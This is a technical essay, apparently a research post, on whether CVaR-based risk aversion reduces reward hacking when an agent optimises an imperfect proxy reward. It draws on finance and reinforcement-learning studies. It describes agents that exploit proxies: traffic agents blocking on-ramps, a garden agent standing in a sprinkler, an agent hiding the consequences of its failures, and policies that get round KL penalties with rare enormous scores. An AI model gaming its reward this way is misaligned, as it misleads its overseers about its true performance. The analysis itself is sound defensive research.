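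This doesn't make the estimates from the far tail accurate. Caccioli and colleagues found that keeping the error to about 5% takes an unrealistically large amount of data for real portfolios, and that changing α makes little difference to that amount. Kondor and colleagues found that portfolios chosen to minimise their worst loss were more sensitive to noise than those chosen to minimise variance.

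A ban on short selling prevents the unlimited gains, but Kondor and colleagues argue that it only hides the instability, because the optimiser then sets many holdings to zero, and the holdings it drops change from sample to sample. They conclude that a risk measure that works fairly well for assessing an existing portfolio can fail badly when used to choose one.

### VaR and CVaR as targets

The risk measure an investor optimises also affects where the losses end up. *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures* (Embrechts, Schied and Wang, 2019) distinguishes the perceived risk of the chosen position, which is its risk under the model the investor used to choose it, from its actual risk under the true model. The gap matters to regulators because a bank sets aside capital according to the perceived risk.

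In their setting, an investor receives payment for taking on possible losses and must raise a fixed amount this way at the lowest risk. VaR ignores the size of losses beyond its quantile, so an investor who minimises VaR pushes as much of the loss as possible past that point. If positions are unlimited, the investor can take ever larger losses in the tail and use the payments to reduce losses elsewhere, so VaR improves without limit. If losses are capped, the position with the lowest VaR usually loses the maximum in a fraction α of cases and a smaller, constant amount in the rest.

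Such a position is very sensitive to errors in the model. Suppose that α = 1% and that, according to the model, a position loses 100 with a probability of 0.9% and 2 otherwise. Its VaR is −2 and its CVaR is −90.2. If the true probability of the large loss is 1.1%, both are −100. This small error makes the actual VaR 98 worse than the model's estimate, but the actual CVaR only 9.8 worse. An investor who optimises VaR will tend to choose positions where the probability of a large loss is just below 1%, because large losses don't worsen VaR until their probability passes that threshold.

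Embrechts and colleagues call a risk measure robust if the actual risk of the chosen position approaches its perceived risk as the model approaches the truth. They prove that VaR generally fails this test, under all the standard ways of measuring how close two models are, and that CVaR generally passes under the following assumptions:

| Limit on the position | What CVaR needs to be robust |
|---|---|
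| No limit | The payment for taking on a loss is never more than 1/α times its expected size. The best position is then free of risk. |
| Between zero and the original loss | Payments vary smoothly with the loss, or are simply proportional to expected losses. Closeness between models must also take the size of losses into account. |
| Between zero and a fixed maximum | The same condition on payments, but any of the standard measures of closeness will do. |

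In all three cases, the original loss is also assumed to have a continuous distribution. The best positions for CVaR often resemble those for VaR, with a large loss in a few outcomes. CVaR doesn't stop an investor from accepting a rare disaster if the payment is high enough, but it does account for the disaster's size.

Wang concludes that, although Goodhart's law affects every risk measure, VaR is a particularly bad regulatory target. In one of his examples, a group at the bank UBS noticed in 2006 that the bank's risk systems treated top-rated bundles of debt as nearly riskless, although the debt paid a premium. UBS increased its holdings of this debt more than tenfold between February 2006 and September 2007. Switching from VaR to CVaR might not have helped. If the systems gave losses on the debt almost no probability, those losses would hardly have affected CVaR either, just as a harm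 that a proxy misses has no effect on the proxy's CVaR.

### Robust to small errors, fragile in small samples

Embrechts and colleagues' finding that CVaR is robust is compatible with Lim and colleagues' finding that it is fragile. Robustness here means only that the gap between actual and perceived risk closes as the model's error shrinks to zero. The gap can still be large when the error is large, as it is with 50 months of data. The simulations are consistent with this. In the market with exponential shocks, the highest true CVaR fell from 10,610 basis points with 50 months of data to 3,388 with 400, close to the lowest value that any simulated portfolio reached.

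Embrechts and colleagues compare CVaR with VaR, whereas Lim and colleagues compare it with variance. The investor in the simulations can also sell short without limit, so small errors can lead to very large positions.

Embrechts and colleagues add that minimising CVaR from historical data could be as problematic as minimising VaR if losses are so heavy-tailed that their average is infinite. That can't explain the fragility in the simulations, because the average loss was finite in all three markets. It could matter in other settings, such as the economics of climate change, where they note that models with infinite averages have come up.

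### From sampling error to a wrong reward

In the portfolio experiments, every recorded return is correct, but the investor has too few of them. The resulting sampling error shrinks as the data grow. Errors in a wrong reward, by contrast, remain however many runs the developer collects.

Selection acts the same way on reward error and sampling error. In the example of the 100 policies, suppose the reward itself gives the proxy's CVaR an error with an SD of 0.5, and the limited number of runs adds an independent sampling error with an SD of 1.5. By the formula above, each source contributes to the winner's overestimate in proportion to its variance.

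| Runs per policy | Overestimate from sampling | Overestimate from the reward | Winner's true CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original number | 3.02 | 0.34 | 1.34 |
| 100 times as many | 0.05 | 0.56 | 2.22 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.56 | 2.24 |

More runs lead to a much better choice of policy, but they also increase the overestimate due to the reward from 0.34 to 0.56. Errors in the reward have more influence on the choice once sampling noise no longer decides which policy wins.

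If a developer runs the winner again and scores the new runs with the same proxy, the overestimate from sampling disappears, but the error in the proxy itself remains. In the first row, the score would fall by about 3.02, an obvious warning. In the last row, the score would stay the same and still be 0.56 too high. The mirage of arbitrage similarly tends to vanish in the next month's data, but an agent that has found a harm its reward misses will keep getting good scores. The developer can find this error only by judging the true return of the new runs.

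The numbers from finance don't apply to most agents. The critical ratio of 1/2 is for portfolios that investors can scale up without limit, and most agents can't scale up a behaviour like that. Limits on what an agent can do are more like a ban on short selling, which caps apparent gains but still lets errors determine the choice. The formula for 100 policies may also overstate the curse in training, because an agent moves in small steps between similar policies that share many errors. But the formula assumes errors are independent of the true CVaR. If the search reaches unfamiliar situations where the proxy overrates harmful policies, selection could do more damage than the formula predicts.

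The portfolio studies are strong evidence that optimising the lower tail creates overestimates there. They don't test whether optimising the upper tail would create the same error at the top. A direct test would use the same proxy to select one policy by its best outcomes and another by its worst, then measure the true returns in both tails of each. If selection is the main source of error, the proxy should overestimate each policy's returns mainly in the tail used to choose it. Both policies should have their largest errors at the same end if the proxy is just less accurate there.

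## When risk aversion changes the choice, and whether for the better

Risk aversion can change the harm a wrong proxy does only if it leads the agent to choose a different option. The six options below, with invented numbers, show when that happens. A risk-neutral agent compares the options by the average of their proxy return U, and a risk-averse agent compares them by the CVaR of U at α = 2%. Neither agent knows the true return V.

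| Option | Outcomes | Average U | CVaR of U | Average V | CVaR of V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Honest | U = V = 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B. Rare overestimate | 99%: U = V = 8; 1%: U = 1,000, V = 0 | 17.92 | 8 | 7.92 | 4 |
| C. Dependable overestimate | U = 20, V = −5 | 20 | 20 | −5 | −5 |
| D. False alarm | 95%: U = V = 14; 5%: U = −60, V = 14 | 10.3 | −60 | 14 | 14 |
| E. Missed harm | 98%: U = V = 11; 2%: U = 11, V = −500 | 11 | 11 | 0.78 | −500 |
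| F. Visible risk | 50%: U = V = 4; 50%: U = V = 20 | 12 | 4 | 12 | 4 |

If all six are available, both agents pick C, which has the lowest average true return. Without C, the risk-neutral agent picks B and the cautious one picks E. Neither picks D, although its true return is the best by either measure.

### The options in pairs

Risk aversion improves the choice between A and B. The rare score of 1,000 adds 10 points to B's average, so the risk-neutral agent picks B. The worst 2% of B's scores are all 8, so the risk-averse agent picks A, which is better on the true objective both on average and by CVaR.

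Between A and C, it changes nothing. C scores 20 every time, so its average and its CVaR are equally wrong.

Risk aversion leads to the worse choice between A and D. False alarms lower D's average score to 10.3, which is still just above A's, but they make up all of D's worst 2% of scores. The risk-averse agent therefore picks A and loses 4 points of true return.

Risk aversion does serious harm in the choice between E and F. F is risky, but the proxy scores it accurately and its worst outcome is still worth 4. E looks perfectly safe because its disasters score the same as its ordinary outcomes. The cautious agent therefore chooses E, giving up an average true return of 12 for one of 0.78 and accepting a 2% chance of losing 500, the kind of outcome people use CVaR to avoid.

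(A switch can also be worthwhile when the proxy is exact. Between A and F, the cautious agent picks A, which lowers the true average by 2 and raises the true CVaR by 6. That is ordinary risk aversion and has nothing to do with proxy error.)

The average true return is the average score minus the average error X. A switch from option i to option j therefore raises the average true return exactly when

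$$E[X_i]-E[X_j]\;>\;E[U_i]-E[U_j].$$

The left side is how much more the proxy overrates i than j, and the right side is how much better i looks than j on average. Switching from B to A passes this test, because the proxy overrates B by 10 points and B looks only 7.92 points better. Switching from D to A fails because the proxy underrates D, and switching from F to E fails because the proxy overrates E by 10.22 points.

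CVaR steers an agent away from options with low scores in their lower tail. Among options with similar averages, this means avoiding those with widely spread scores. This helps if a wide spread indicates that the proxy overestimates an option, as it does when the proxy makes rare, enormous overestimates. But false alarms also widen the spread, and they make the proxy underestimate an option. When the proxy misses a harm, it overestimates the option, yet the spread is narrower than it should be.

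An agent needs only a little caution to choose A over B. CVaR at α = 95% is the average of all but the best 5% of scores. At that level B scores 8, A 10, D 10.1, E 11 and F 11.6, so the agent picks the better option in every pair except A and C. The same is true for any α between about 92.5% and 99.2%. These limits depend on the invented numbers, but in general an agent can ignore a rare overestimate by leaving out only the share of outcomes in which it occurs. Lowering α further puts more weight on the worst scores, where false alarms do the most damage.

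A mild α has a drawback, though. Overestimates begin to count toward the objective once they make up more than 1 − α of the outcomes, which is 5% at α = 95% but 98% at α = 2%. An agent that can make its overestimates more common will pass 5% much sooner than 98%.

### The CVaR of a policy with rare, enormous scores

Option B is a small version of the policy that Kwa and colleagues constructed to get around a KL penalty. Their policy scores above a high threshold t with probability c/t. They calculate its average and its KL divergence but not its CVaR, so the CVaR derivation below is not theirs, though it needs only their construction.

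Let Q be the starting policy, P the new one, and p the probability that Q scores above t. The construction multiplies the probability of every outcome that scores t or less by the same factor,

$$k=\frac{1-c/t}{1-p}.$$

Because Q has a finite mean, p shrinks faster than 1/t. For large t, p is therefore smaller than c/t, and k is slightly below 1.

Take any α below 1, and let t be large enough that c/t is at most 1 − α. The worst fraction α of P's outcomes then all score t or less. They are the same outcomes as the worst fraction α/k of Q's, in the same proportions, so

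$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(P)=\text{CVaR}_{\alpha/k}(Q).$$

The new policy has the CVaR that the old one had at a very slightly higher level. If m is the average score of Q's outcomes between the worst α and the worst α/k, the increase is

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(P)-\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Q)=(1-k)\big(m-\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Q)\big)\;\le\;\frac{c}{t}\big(m-\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Q)\big).$$

As t grows, m approaches the VaR of Q, so the bracket stays finite and the increase falls to zero.

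In the table's example, c = 10, the chance of scoring above a large x is 1/x², and low scores follow a standard normal distribution. Scores above t then average 2t, so the average rises by 20, twice the guaranteed 10.

| Threshold t | Probability of exceeding t after training | Rise in the average | Rise in CVaR at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 20 | 0.039 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 20 | 0.0037 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 20 | 0.0004 |

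Kwa and colleagues also describe a more extreme policy, which scores above t with probability 1/t^0.8. As t rises, its average score grows without limit, while its KL divergence still falls to zero. The same derivation applies with 1/t^0.8 in place of c/t, so the rise in CVaR also falls to zero.

CVaR removes the incentive to seek rare outcomes with enormous proxy scores, but it doesn't create an incentive to avoid them. A cautious agent that happens to produce a few has no reason to stop, even if they are terrible under the true objective.

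### Enormous scores on every run

A cautious agent can still exploit a heavy upper tail if it does so dependably, as in option C. Suppose that it scores above t on every run. Its CVaR is then above t at every α. The KL divergence is log(1/p), which is 2 log t under the 1/x² tail, or about 14 nats at t = 1,000. If the agent pays a fixed penalty of β per nat, it ends up with at least

$$t-2\beta\log t ,$$

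which grows without limit whatever the value of β. The argument works for any heavy tail, because log(1/p) then grows more slowly than t. A fixed KL penalty therefore fails for a CVaR maximiser as well as for a risk-neutral agent. The true return is no better protected, since Kwa and colleagues' result on selecting scores above a threshold applies directly. If the error is independent of V and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average V returns to its starting level.

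Such a policy would be much easier to notice than one with rare jackpots, however, because it produces an extreme score every time.

A limit on the total KL divergence works better than a fixed penalty. For CVaR to exceed a score s, more than a fraction 1 − α of the runs must score above s. If the starting policy does so with probability p(s), this requires a KL divergence of at least

$$(1-\alpha)\log\frac{1}{p(s)}-H,\qquad H=-\alpha\log\alpha-(1-\alpha)\log(1-\alpha).$$

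H is never more than 0.69. Under the 1/x² tail, an agent with a limit of 5 nats can raise its CVaR at 2% to at most about 13.5, and one with a limit of 10 nats can raise it to at most about 173. A risk-neutral agent with either limit can raise its average without bound. CVaR offers the most protection against heavy-tailed overestimates when training holds the KL divergence near a target, which is the kind of training Kwa and colleagues were most pessimistic about.

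CVaR protects less against overestimates at a mild α. At α = 95%, an agent that scores above 27,000 on 6% of its runs has a CVaR of about 300, with a KL divergence of only about 1 nat. Developers who choose a mild α to reduce the damage from false alarms therefore give up some of this protection.

### Unequal gains from the two tails

Heavy upper and lower tails have different effects on an agent that maximises an average. If the agent moves a probability ε from ordinary outcomes to scores above t, its average score rises by about εt or more. With a heavy upper tail there are always higher scores to move to, so the gain has no limit.

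An agent can also gain by abandoning its worst outcomes. If it drops the worst fraction ε and spreads their probability over the rest in proportion, its average rises by

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\big(E[U]-\text{CVaR}_\varepsilon(U)\big).$$

This amount is finite when the lower tail has a finite mean, and it falls to zero with ε. Once the agent stops producing those outcomes, it has nothing more to gain from them. In the earlier example, where the chance of an error below −x is 1/x², dropping the lowest 1% of scores raises the average by only about 0.2. CVaR at α = 1% rises much more, but that gain is also limited, because dropping outcomes can't raise CVaR above the scores that remain.

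This asymmetry supports the view that heavy-tailed error is more dangerous at the top. But it concerns the agent's gain in proxy return, which is a poor guide to people's loss in true return. By choosing E over F, the cautious agent raises proxy CVaR by 7 points but lowers true CVaR by 504.

CVaR itself responds to single outcomes in the opposite way from the gains above. Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010), in *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures*, calculated how much one extra outcome changes a risk estimate from a large sample. With high returns counted as good, adding an outcome z to n others changes CVaR by about

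$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\text{VaR}-\text{CVaR}-\frac{(\text{VaR}-z)^+}{\alpha}\right],$$

where the last bracket is zero if z is above VaR. Every outcome above VaR therefore has the same small effect, whether it is slightly above or a million points above. Below VaR, the effect grows in proportion to the distance and has no limit.

Adding a score of +100 to 1,000 standard normal scores raises CVaR at α = 2% by about 0.0004, while adding a score of −100 lowers it by about 4.9. Either addition moves the plain average by only 0.1. Under CVaR, a single very low score given in error can therefore make a good policy look terrible, but a single very high score can't make a bad policy look good.

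Cont and colleagues also used 1,000 loss scenarios for a derivatives portfolio at the bank Société Générale. For the worst 1%, expected shortfall was $9.29 million and VaR was $8.89 million. According to their formula, one additional loss of $20 million would raise expected shortfall by about 12%. The effect on VaR is bounded, however large the loss.

They propose a less sensitive measure that leaves out the most extreme losses as well, perhaps by averaging the outcomes between the worst 0.5% and the worst 2%. This would limit the damage from false alarms rarer than 0.5%, but it wouldn't help with option D, where false alarms make up 5% of outcomes. It would also ignore real disasters that the proxy scores correctly.

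Cont and colleagues compare the measures on a fixed position. Embrechts and colleagues object to this because the choice of measure affects which positions investors take. Their objection seems to apply to the trimmed measure too. Much like an investor who minimises VaR, an agent that maximised the trimmed measure would have no reason to avoid disasters rare enough to fall in the part the measure leaves out. Trimming is safer for assessing a policy that someone has already chosen than for choosing one.

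### Constant and varying error

If the proxy reward is too high by the same amount b for every outcome of an option, the option's CVaR is also too high by b. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (2017) explains this property, called translation invariance, in terms of money set aside to cover a robot's costs. If operating the robot adds a fixed charge, the owner should set aside that much more. The property is reasonable for a known charge, but it means that computing CVaR doesn't reveal a constant error in the proxy.

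Variation in the error can cancel an overestimate. Suppose that an option always has a true return of 10, and that the proxy's error is normal with an average of b and an SD of s. At α = 2%,

$$\text{CVaR}(U)=10+b-2.42\,s .$$

With b = 5 and no variation, CVaR is 15. With an SD of 3, it is 7.7, which is below the true value, although the average score is still 15. An SD of about 2.1 is enough to cancel the overestimate.

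If the true return also varies, and the proxy's error averages b at every level of the true return, the proxy's CVaR is at most b above the true CVaR, because noise with an average of zero never improves expected shortfall, as Embrechts and colleagues note.

In a search over many options, a CVaR maximiser will thus favour options that the proxy consistently overrates. That makes the optimizer's curse harder to spot, because the winner's scores don't vary enough to suggest a problem. A risk-neutral agent has no such preference, and its overrated winners are more likely to have erratic scores.

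However, CVaR penalises low scores, and varying error doesn't always produce them. In option E, the error is zero in 98% of outcomes and 511 in the rest. This exactly offsets the variation in the true return, so the score is always 11. An agent that learned to hide the consequences of its failures would produce errors like this.

### Misjudged probabilities and misjudged values

CVaR is also the lowest average that a limited reweighting of the outcomes can produce, and this makes clear what kind of mistake it protects against. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, write this dual form as

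$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(U)=\inf_q\,E[qU],\qquad 0\le q\le\frac{1}{\alpha},\quad E[q]=1 .$$

Here inf means the lowest possible value, and q multiplies the probability of each outcome, by at most 50 at α = 2%.

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) extends this to decisions made in several steps. They imagine an adversary that changes the probabilities of moving from one situation to the next, but can multiply the probability of any one run by at most 1/α. If 1/α is 50, the adversary could use the whole factor on one step, or multiply each of ten steps by about 1.48, but it can't make the worst happen at every step. They prove that the average cost under the worst such changes equals the CVaR of the original cost, and conclude that an agent that minimises CVaR is also robust to errors in its model of the world.

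The adversary changes only the probabilities, so each run keeps its original cost, or score for a proxy. CVaR therefore protects against misjudged probabilities but not misjudged values. In option E, the adversary can raise the chance of disaster from 2% to 100%, and the average score is still 11, because the disaster itself scores 11. In option D, the adversary only has to multiply the probability of the false alarm by 20 to make it certain, and the average falls to −60.

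The same reasoning shows how much protection is left when the values are wrong. If the true probabilities are at most 1/α times the assumed ones, the average proxy return can't be below CVaR, but the average true return can be lower by the average error. The adversary can concentrate on the largest errors too, so the guarantee is only

$$E'[V]\;\ge\;\text{CVaR}_\alpha(U)-\big(\text{the average of the largest fraction } \alpha \text{ of } X\big),$$

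where E′ is the average under the true probabilities. For option E the right side is 11 − 511 = −500, and this is the true average if the disaster is certain. A smaller α allows for larger mistakes about probability but also leaves more room for the largest errors in value.

The protection against misjudged probabilities applies to the average return, but CVaR itself is sensitive to such errors. Ni and Lai consider a return that is 0 with probability p, where p is at most α, and 1 otherwise, so its CVaR is 1 − p/α. At α = 2%, an error of 0.1 percentage points in p changes the average return by 0.001 and CVaR by 0.05.

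Errors in learned rewards can be magnified in the same way. Ni and Lai study an agent that learns its reward from people's comparisons, of which an adversary reverses up to C. They bound the agent's regret, the total amount by which its true CVaR falls short of the best possible over K runs. Apart from smaller terms and logarithms, the bound is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{K}{\alpha}}+\frac{C}{\alpha}.$$

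Lowering α from 100% to 2% multiplies the part of the upper bound due to ordinary noise by about 7 and the part due to reversed comparisons by 50. The weights q average one, which limits the effect of noise spread across all the runs, but a reversed comparison may affect exactly the runs with a weight of 50. Typical damage could be much smaller than the bound.

Planning over several steps can introduce a further error, even with a perfect reward. Chow and colleagues' algorithm breaks CVaR into separate problems for each step. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives an example where this method predicts a CVaR of 100 for actions whose true CVaR is 0, and therefore chooses them. Godbout and Durand found that the method can go wrong even when it only evaluates a given policy, because the risk levels it assigns to later steps may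 be inconsistent. The dual form remains correct for the return of a whole run, so an agent that scores complete runs and averages the worst ones avoids this problem.

Reweighting also can't add outcomes to which the model assigns zero probability. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (2025) contrasts reweighting methods with ones based on Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Wasserstein methods can include outcomes outside the original set, so they can allow for values that the proxy never assigned.

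Yet a uniform allowance for wrong values wouldn't change the agent's choice. Suppose an adversary may lower each option's scores by up to δ on average. It does the most damage by concentrating the whole reduction on the worst fraction α of outcomes, which lowers every option's CVaR by δ/α. The order of the options stays the same, so the agent still picks C from the full table, and E if C isn't available. The allowance has to be larger for options where the proxy is less reliable, and a single proxy's scores don't show which options those are. An agent could get some of that information by comparing several hypotheses about the reward, and could then be cautious where they disagree.

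## Experiments with cautious training on imperfect rewards

An agent can be cautious about outcomes or about the reward itself. CVaR makes it cautious about outcomes by training it to improve the ones that score worst under a single proxy. To make it cautious about the reward, developers consider several rewards that could each be right and train the agent to do well on the least favourable one. The lower tail then consists of pessimistic hypotheses about the reward, and the agent may still maximise a plain average over outcomes under each.

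None of the experiments described here compares risk-neutral and CVaR training while measuring proxy error in both tails. The CVaR experiments measure little besides the proxy, and the experiments that measure true return report only averages.

### Training on the worst responses

In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to complete film reviews positively and to continue rude comments without toxicity. The proxy was a reward model for each task. Their algorithm builds on the standard CVaR method, which learns only from the lowest-scoring completions in each batch. To counter "blindness to success", the failure to learn from high-scoring completions, they started with a model already tuned on good examples. They also trained on the whole batch at first, then gradually shrank it to the worst fraction α.

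The table compares this with ordinary training on the average return. It shows the average score on the prompts that were initially most negative or toxic, and higher is better.

| Task and model | Ordinary training | Cautious training |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, GPT-2 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Wikipedia comments, GPT-2 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| Toxic web text, GPT-2 | 2.56 | 2.83 |
| Film reviews, GPT-J | −1.51 | −1.11 |

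The film results are uncertain because GPT-2's scores varied between training runs (standard deviation 0.37 for ordinary training and 0.51 for cautious training) and the GPT-J result comes from a single run. The toxicity results varied much less. Cautious training also raised scores on easier prompts, though its advantage was clearest on the hardest ones.

These gains are in proxy return, because automatic classifiers of sentiment and toxicity supplied the scores. One example suggests how the proxy and the true return could differ. In the prompt, a reviewer called a film awful and its plot stupid, and the text broke off at the words "The acting". The cautious model wrote that the acting was fantastic and that the reviewer would watch the film over and over again. This continuation scored 0.69, compared with −1.50 for the ordinary model's, but most readers would find the resulting review incoherent.

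Chaudhary and colleagues also measured how varied each model's wording was and how well the model predicted a fixed set of positive texts. On film reviews, cautious training hardly changed the variety but made the predictions slightly worse, raising perplexity (which is higher when a model predicts text less well) from 44.3 to 47.4. Making training more cautious by lowering α from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the average proxy score from 1.57 to 1.76, but it also raised perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6.

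The "worst" cases in this study are difficult prompts, so the results don't show how bad a model's worst response to a given prompt is. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, measured that instead. They built a model that takes α as an input, so that a user can choose how cautious it should be. Its training uses a formula for CVaR from Rockafellar and Uryasev:

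$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(U)=\max_\eta\Big\{\eta-\frac{1}{\alpha}E\big[(\eta-U)^+\big]\Big\}.$$

Here (η − U)⁺ is the amount by which a score U falls below a threshold η, and the best threshold is VaR. A second network predicts the threshold for each prompt and α.

For comparison, they also trained separate models at fixed levels with Chaudhary and colleagues' method. The table gives the CVaR of the proxy scores for three of these models. Higher is better in every column.

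| Trained at | Harmlessness, worst 20% | Harmlessness, worst 80% | Film reviews, worst 20% | Film reviews, worst 80% | Non-toxicity, worst 20% | Non-toxicity, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 | −0.105 | −0.086 |
| α = 0.5 | 5.75 | 9.10 | 0.45 | 0.84 | −0.174 | −0.083 |
| α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 | −0.292 | −0.094 |

The comparison includes no model trained on the plain average, so the closest to a risk-neutral baseline is the model trained at α = 0.9. Training on a narrower tail raised the worst scores on all three tasks. It seems to have lowered the broader average on film reviews, but those scores had a standard deviation of about 0.25 across runs.

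The table's CVaR figures are too inconsistent to show how cautious training affected the best responses. If they were consistent, we could calculate the average score in each part of the range from CVaR at several levels. But for the film model trained at α = 0.9, CVaR is 0.69 for the worst 60% of responses and 0.89 for the worst 80%. The responses between those levels would have to average (0.8 × 0.89 − 0.6 × 0.69)/0.2 = 1.49, which is impossible because the score is a probability.

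Liu, Wu and colleagues also had a separate language model, Gemma 4 31B, judge the responses for safety. On the harmlessness task, their cautious model beat the untrained one in essentially every comparison, so its high proxy scores did not come only from exploiting the reward model. But the judge compared cautious models only with each other and with untrained ones, so the results don't show whether caution beats ordinary training. Liu, Wu and colleagues suggest having people score several responses to each prompt and averaging the lowest scores to estimate the CVaR of the true return.

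### Flattening high scores

In the formula above, every response that scores above the threshold contributes η, and each point a response falls below the threshold subtracts 1/α from that. CVaR is therefore the average of a reshaped score that is flat above the threshold and steep below it. Developers can also reshape the reward directly and train on its plain average.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) compares each response with M reference responses to the same prompt, which have proxy scores U₁ to U_M, and uses the reward

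$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma(U-U_m),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}} .$$

This is the reward model's estimate of the probability that the response is better than a reference response. The probability can't exceed 1, so raising a score from 5 points above the reference to 50 points above adds less than 0.01 to it.

However, σ flattens low scores as much as high ones. It curves like a risk-averse objective above the reference and like a risk-seeking one below it. In contrast, log σ flattens at the top but keeps falling at the bottom. The table compares σ and log σ for three invented policies, with scores relative to a single reference response.

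| Policy | Average score | Average of σ | Average of log σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always +1 | 1 | 0.73 | −0.31 |
| 0 in 99% of cases, +1,000 in 1% | 10 | 0.51 | −0.69 |
| +2 in 95% of cases, −50 in 5% | −0.6 | 0.84 | −2.62 |

Each objective picks a different policy. The plain average picks the one with the rare enormous score, which both reshaped rewards reject. The average of σ picks the policy with occasional scores of −50, which is the right choice if those scores are false alarms but a terrible one if they reflect real disasters. The average of log σ picks the steady policy, as CVaR at 5% would.

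Reshaping therefore protects well against rare overestimates. How it treats low scores should depend on whether the developer worries more about false alarms or disasters. Reshaping can't reveal a harm that the original score doesn't reflect, because the reshaped score depends only on the original one.

### A guarantee from correlation

Training cautiously on a proxy reward requires some idea of how wrong the proxy could be. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start from a reference policy, such as a model of ordinary human driving. They assume that the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation r over the situations and actions this policy produces. They define reward hacking as optimising the proxy and getting a lower average true return than the reference policy.

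Their theorem limits how much of a gain in proxy reward can be error. Let g_U be the rise in average proxy reward from the reference policy to the trained one, in SDs of the proxy reward under the reference policy, and let g_V be the same for the true reward. Then

$$g_V\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\Big(g_U-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big),\qquad \chi^2=\sum_x\frac{P(x)^2}{Q(x)}-1 .$$

The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far training has moved the agent from the reference policy. Here x is a combination of situation and action, Q(x) is its probability under the reference policy, and P(x) is its probability after training.

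To prove the theorem, we scale both rewards to have a mean of 0 and an SD of 1 under the reference policy. The proxy reward is then r times the true reward plus a remainder, which has a variance of 1 − r² and is uncorrelated with the true reward. After training, g_U equals r × g_V plus the new average of the remainder. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that average can't exceed √((1 − r²)χ²), and rearranging gives the theorem.

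With r = 0.9 and χ² = 1, for example, up to 0.44 SDs of proxy gain could be pure error, so a proxy gain of 0.8 SDs guarantees a true gain of at least 0.40 SDs. With r = 0.5, up to 0.87 SDs could be error, so the same proxy gain doesn't guarantee any true gain.

The chi-squared divergence (χ²) closes the loophole that Kwa and colleagues found in the KL penalty. In the earlier example, where training raised the chance of exceeding a score of 1,000 from one in a million to 1%, the KL divergence was only 0.08 nats, but χ² is about 100. In general, if the reference policy exceeds t with probability p(t) and the trained agent does so with probability c/t, then χ² is about c²/(t²p(t)). This grows without limit as t rises if the proxy return has finite variance, which it must have for a correlation to be defined.

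To apply the theorem, Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the agent's situations and actions from those of the reference policy. They use its output to estimate P(x)/Q(x) and lower the reward wherever that ratio is high. Comparing situations as well as actions matters because small changes in action can add up. In a diabetes simulator, an agent that gave slightly less insulin at each step pushed blood glucose far outside the healthy range.

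They tested five environments:

- **Traffic:** the proxy is average speed, and the true objective is short commutes.
- **Pandemic:** the proxy leaves out the political cost of restrictions.
- **Diabetes:** the proxy is the cost of insulin, and the true objective is the patient's health.
- **Chatbot:** the proxy is a small reward model, and a larger one stands in for the true reward.
- **Tomato garden:** the agent should water tomatoes, but the proxy also pays it for standing in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered.

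The risk-neutral baseline agent maximises the average proxy return with no penalty. The table gives average true returns, in thousands for traffic and diabetes. Where there were two versions of the penalty on situations, the chi-squared column gives the better result.

| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy alone | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
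| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.68 |
| Diabetes | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato garden | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Training on the proxy alone produced a policy that did worse than the reference policy every time. In the traffic simulator, the agent's cars blocked the on-ramps so that the motorway moved faster, while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely. Laidlaw and colleagues' plots show that agents trained without a penalty usually moved to situations with a high proxy reward and a low true reward, which the reference policy hardly ever reached, so the damage came from outcomes at the top of the range of U.

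The penalty prevented this, but Laidlaw and colleagues chose its strength using the true return, which a developer can't normally do. In the pandemic simulator, the penalty also recovered only part of the achievable true return, since an agent trained on the true reward reached −2.65. The results are averages, so they don't show whether the worst or the best true outcomes improved. Researchers could use these environments to compare risk-neutral and CVaR training directly, because they can calculate the true reward there.

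### The worst reward that fits the evidence

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the agent against the worst reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. That reward tends to be low wherever the agent goes more often than the reference policy does. They solve for it exactly, which leaves the agent with the objective

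$$r\,g_U-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,(\chi^2-g_U^2)} .$$

This is also a lower bound on g_V, and it is never weaker than Laidlaw and colleagues' bound because it is the exact minimum over all the rewards that fit. In the example with r = 0.9, χ² = 1 and g_U = 0.8, it guarantees a true gain of 0.46 instead of 0.40. But both bounds are positive only when g_U exceeds √((1 − r²)χ²), so they guarantee an improvement in the same cases.

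A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration, and considers only the worst weights. This rules out bizarre rewards, but it depends on having the right features.

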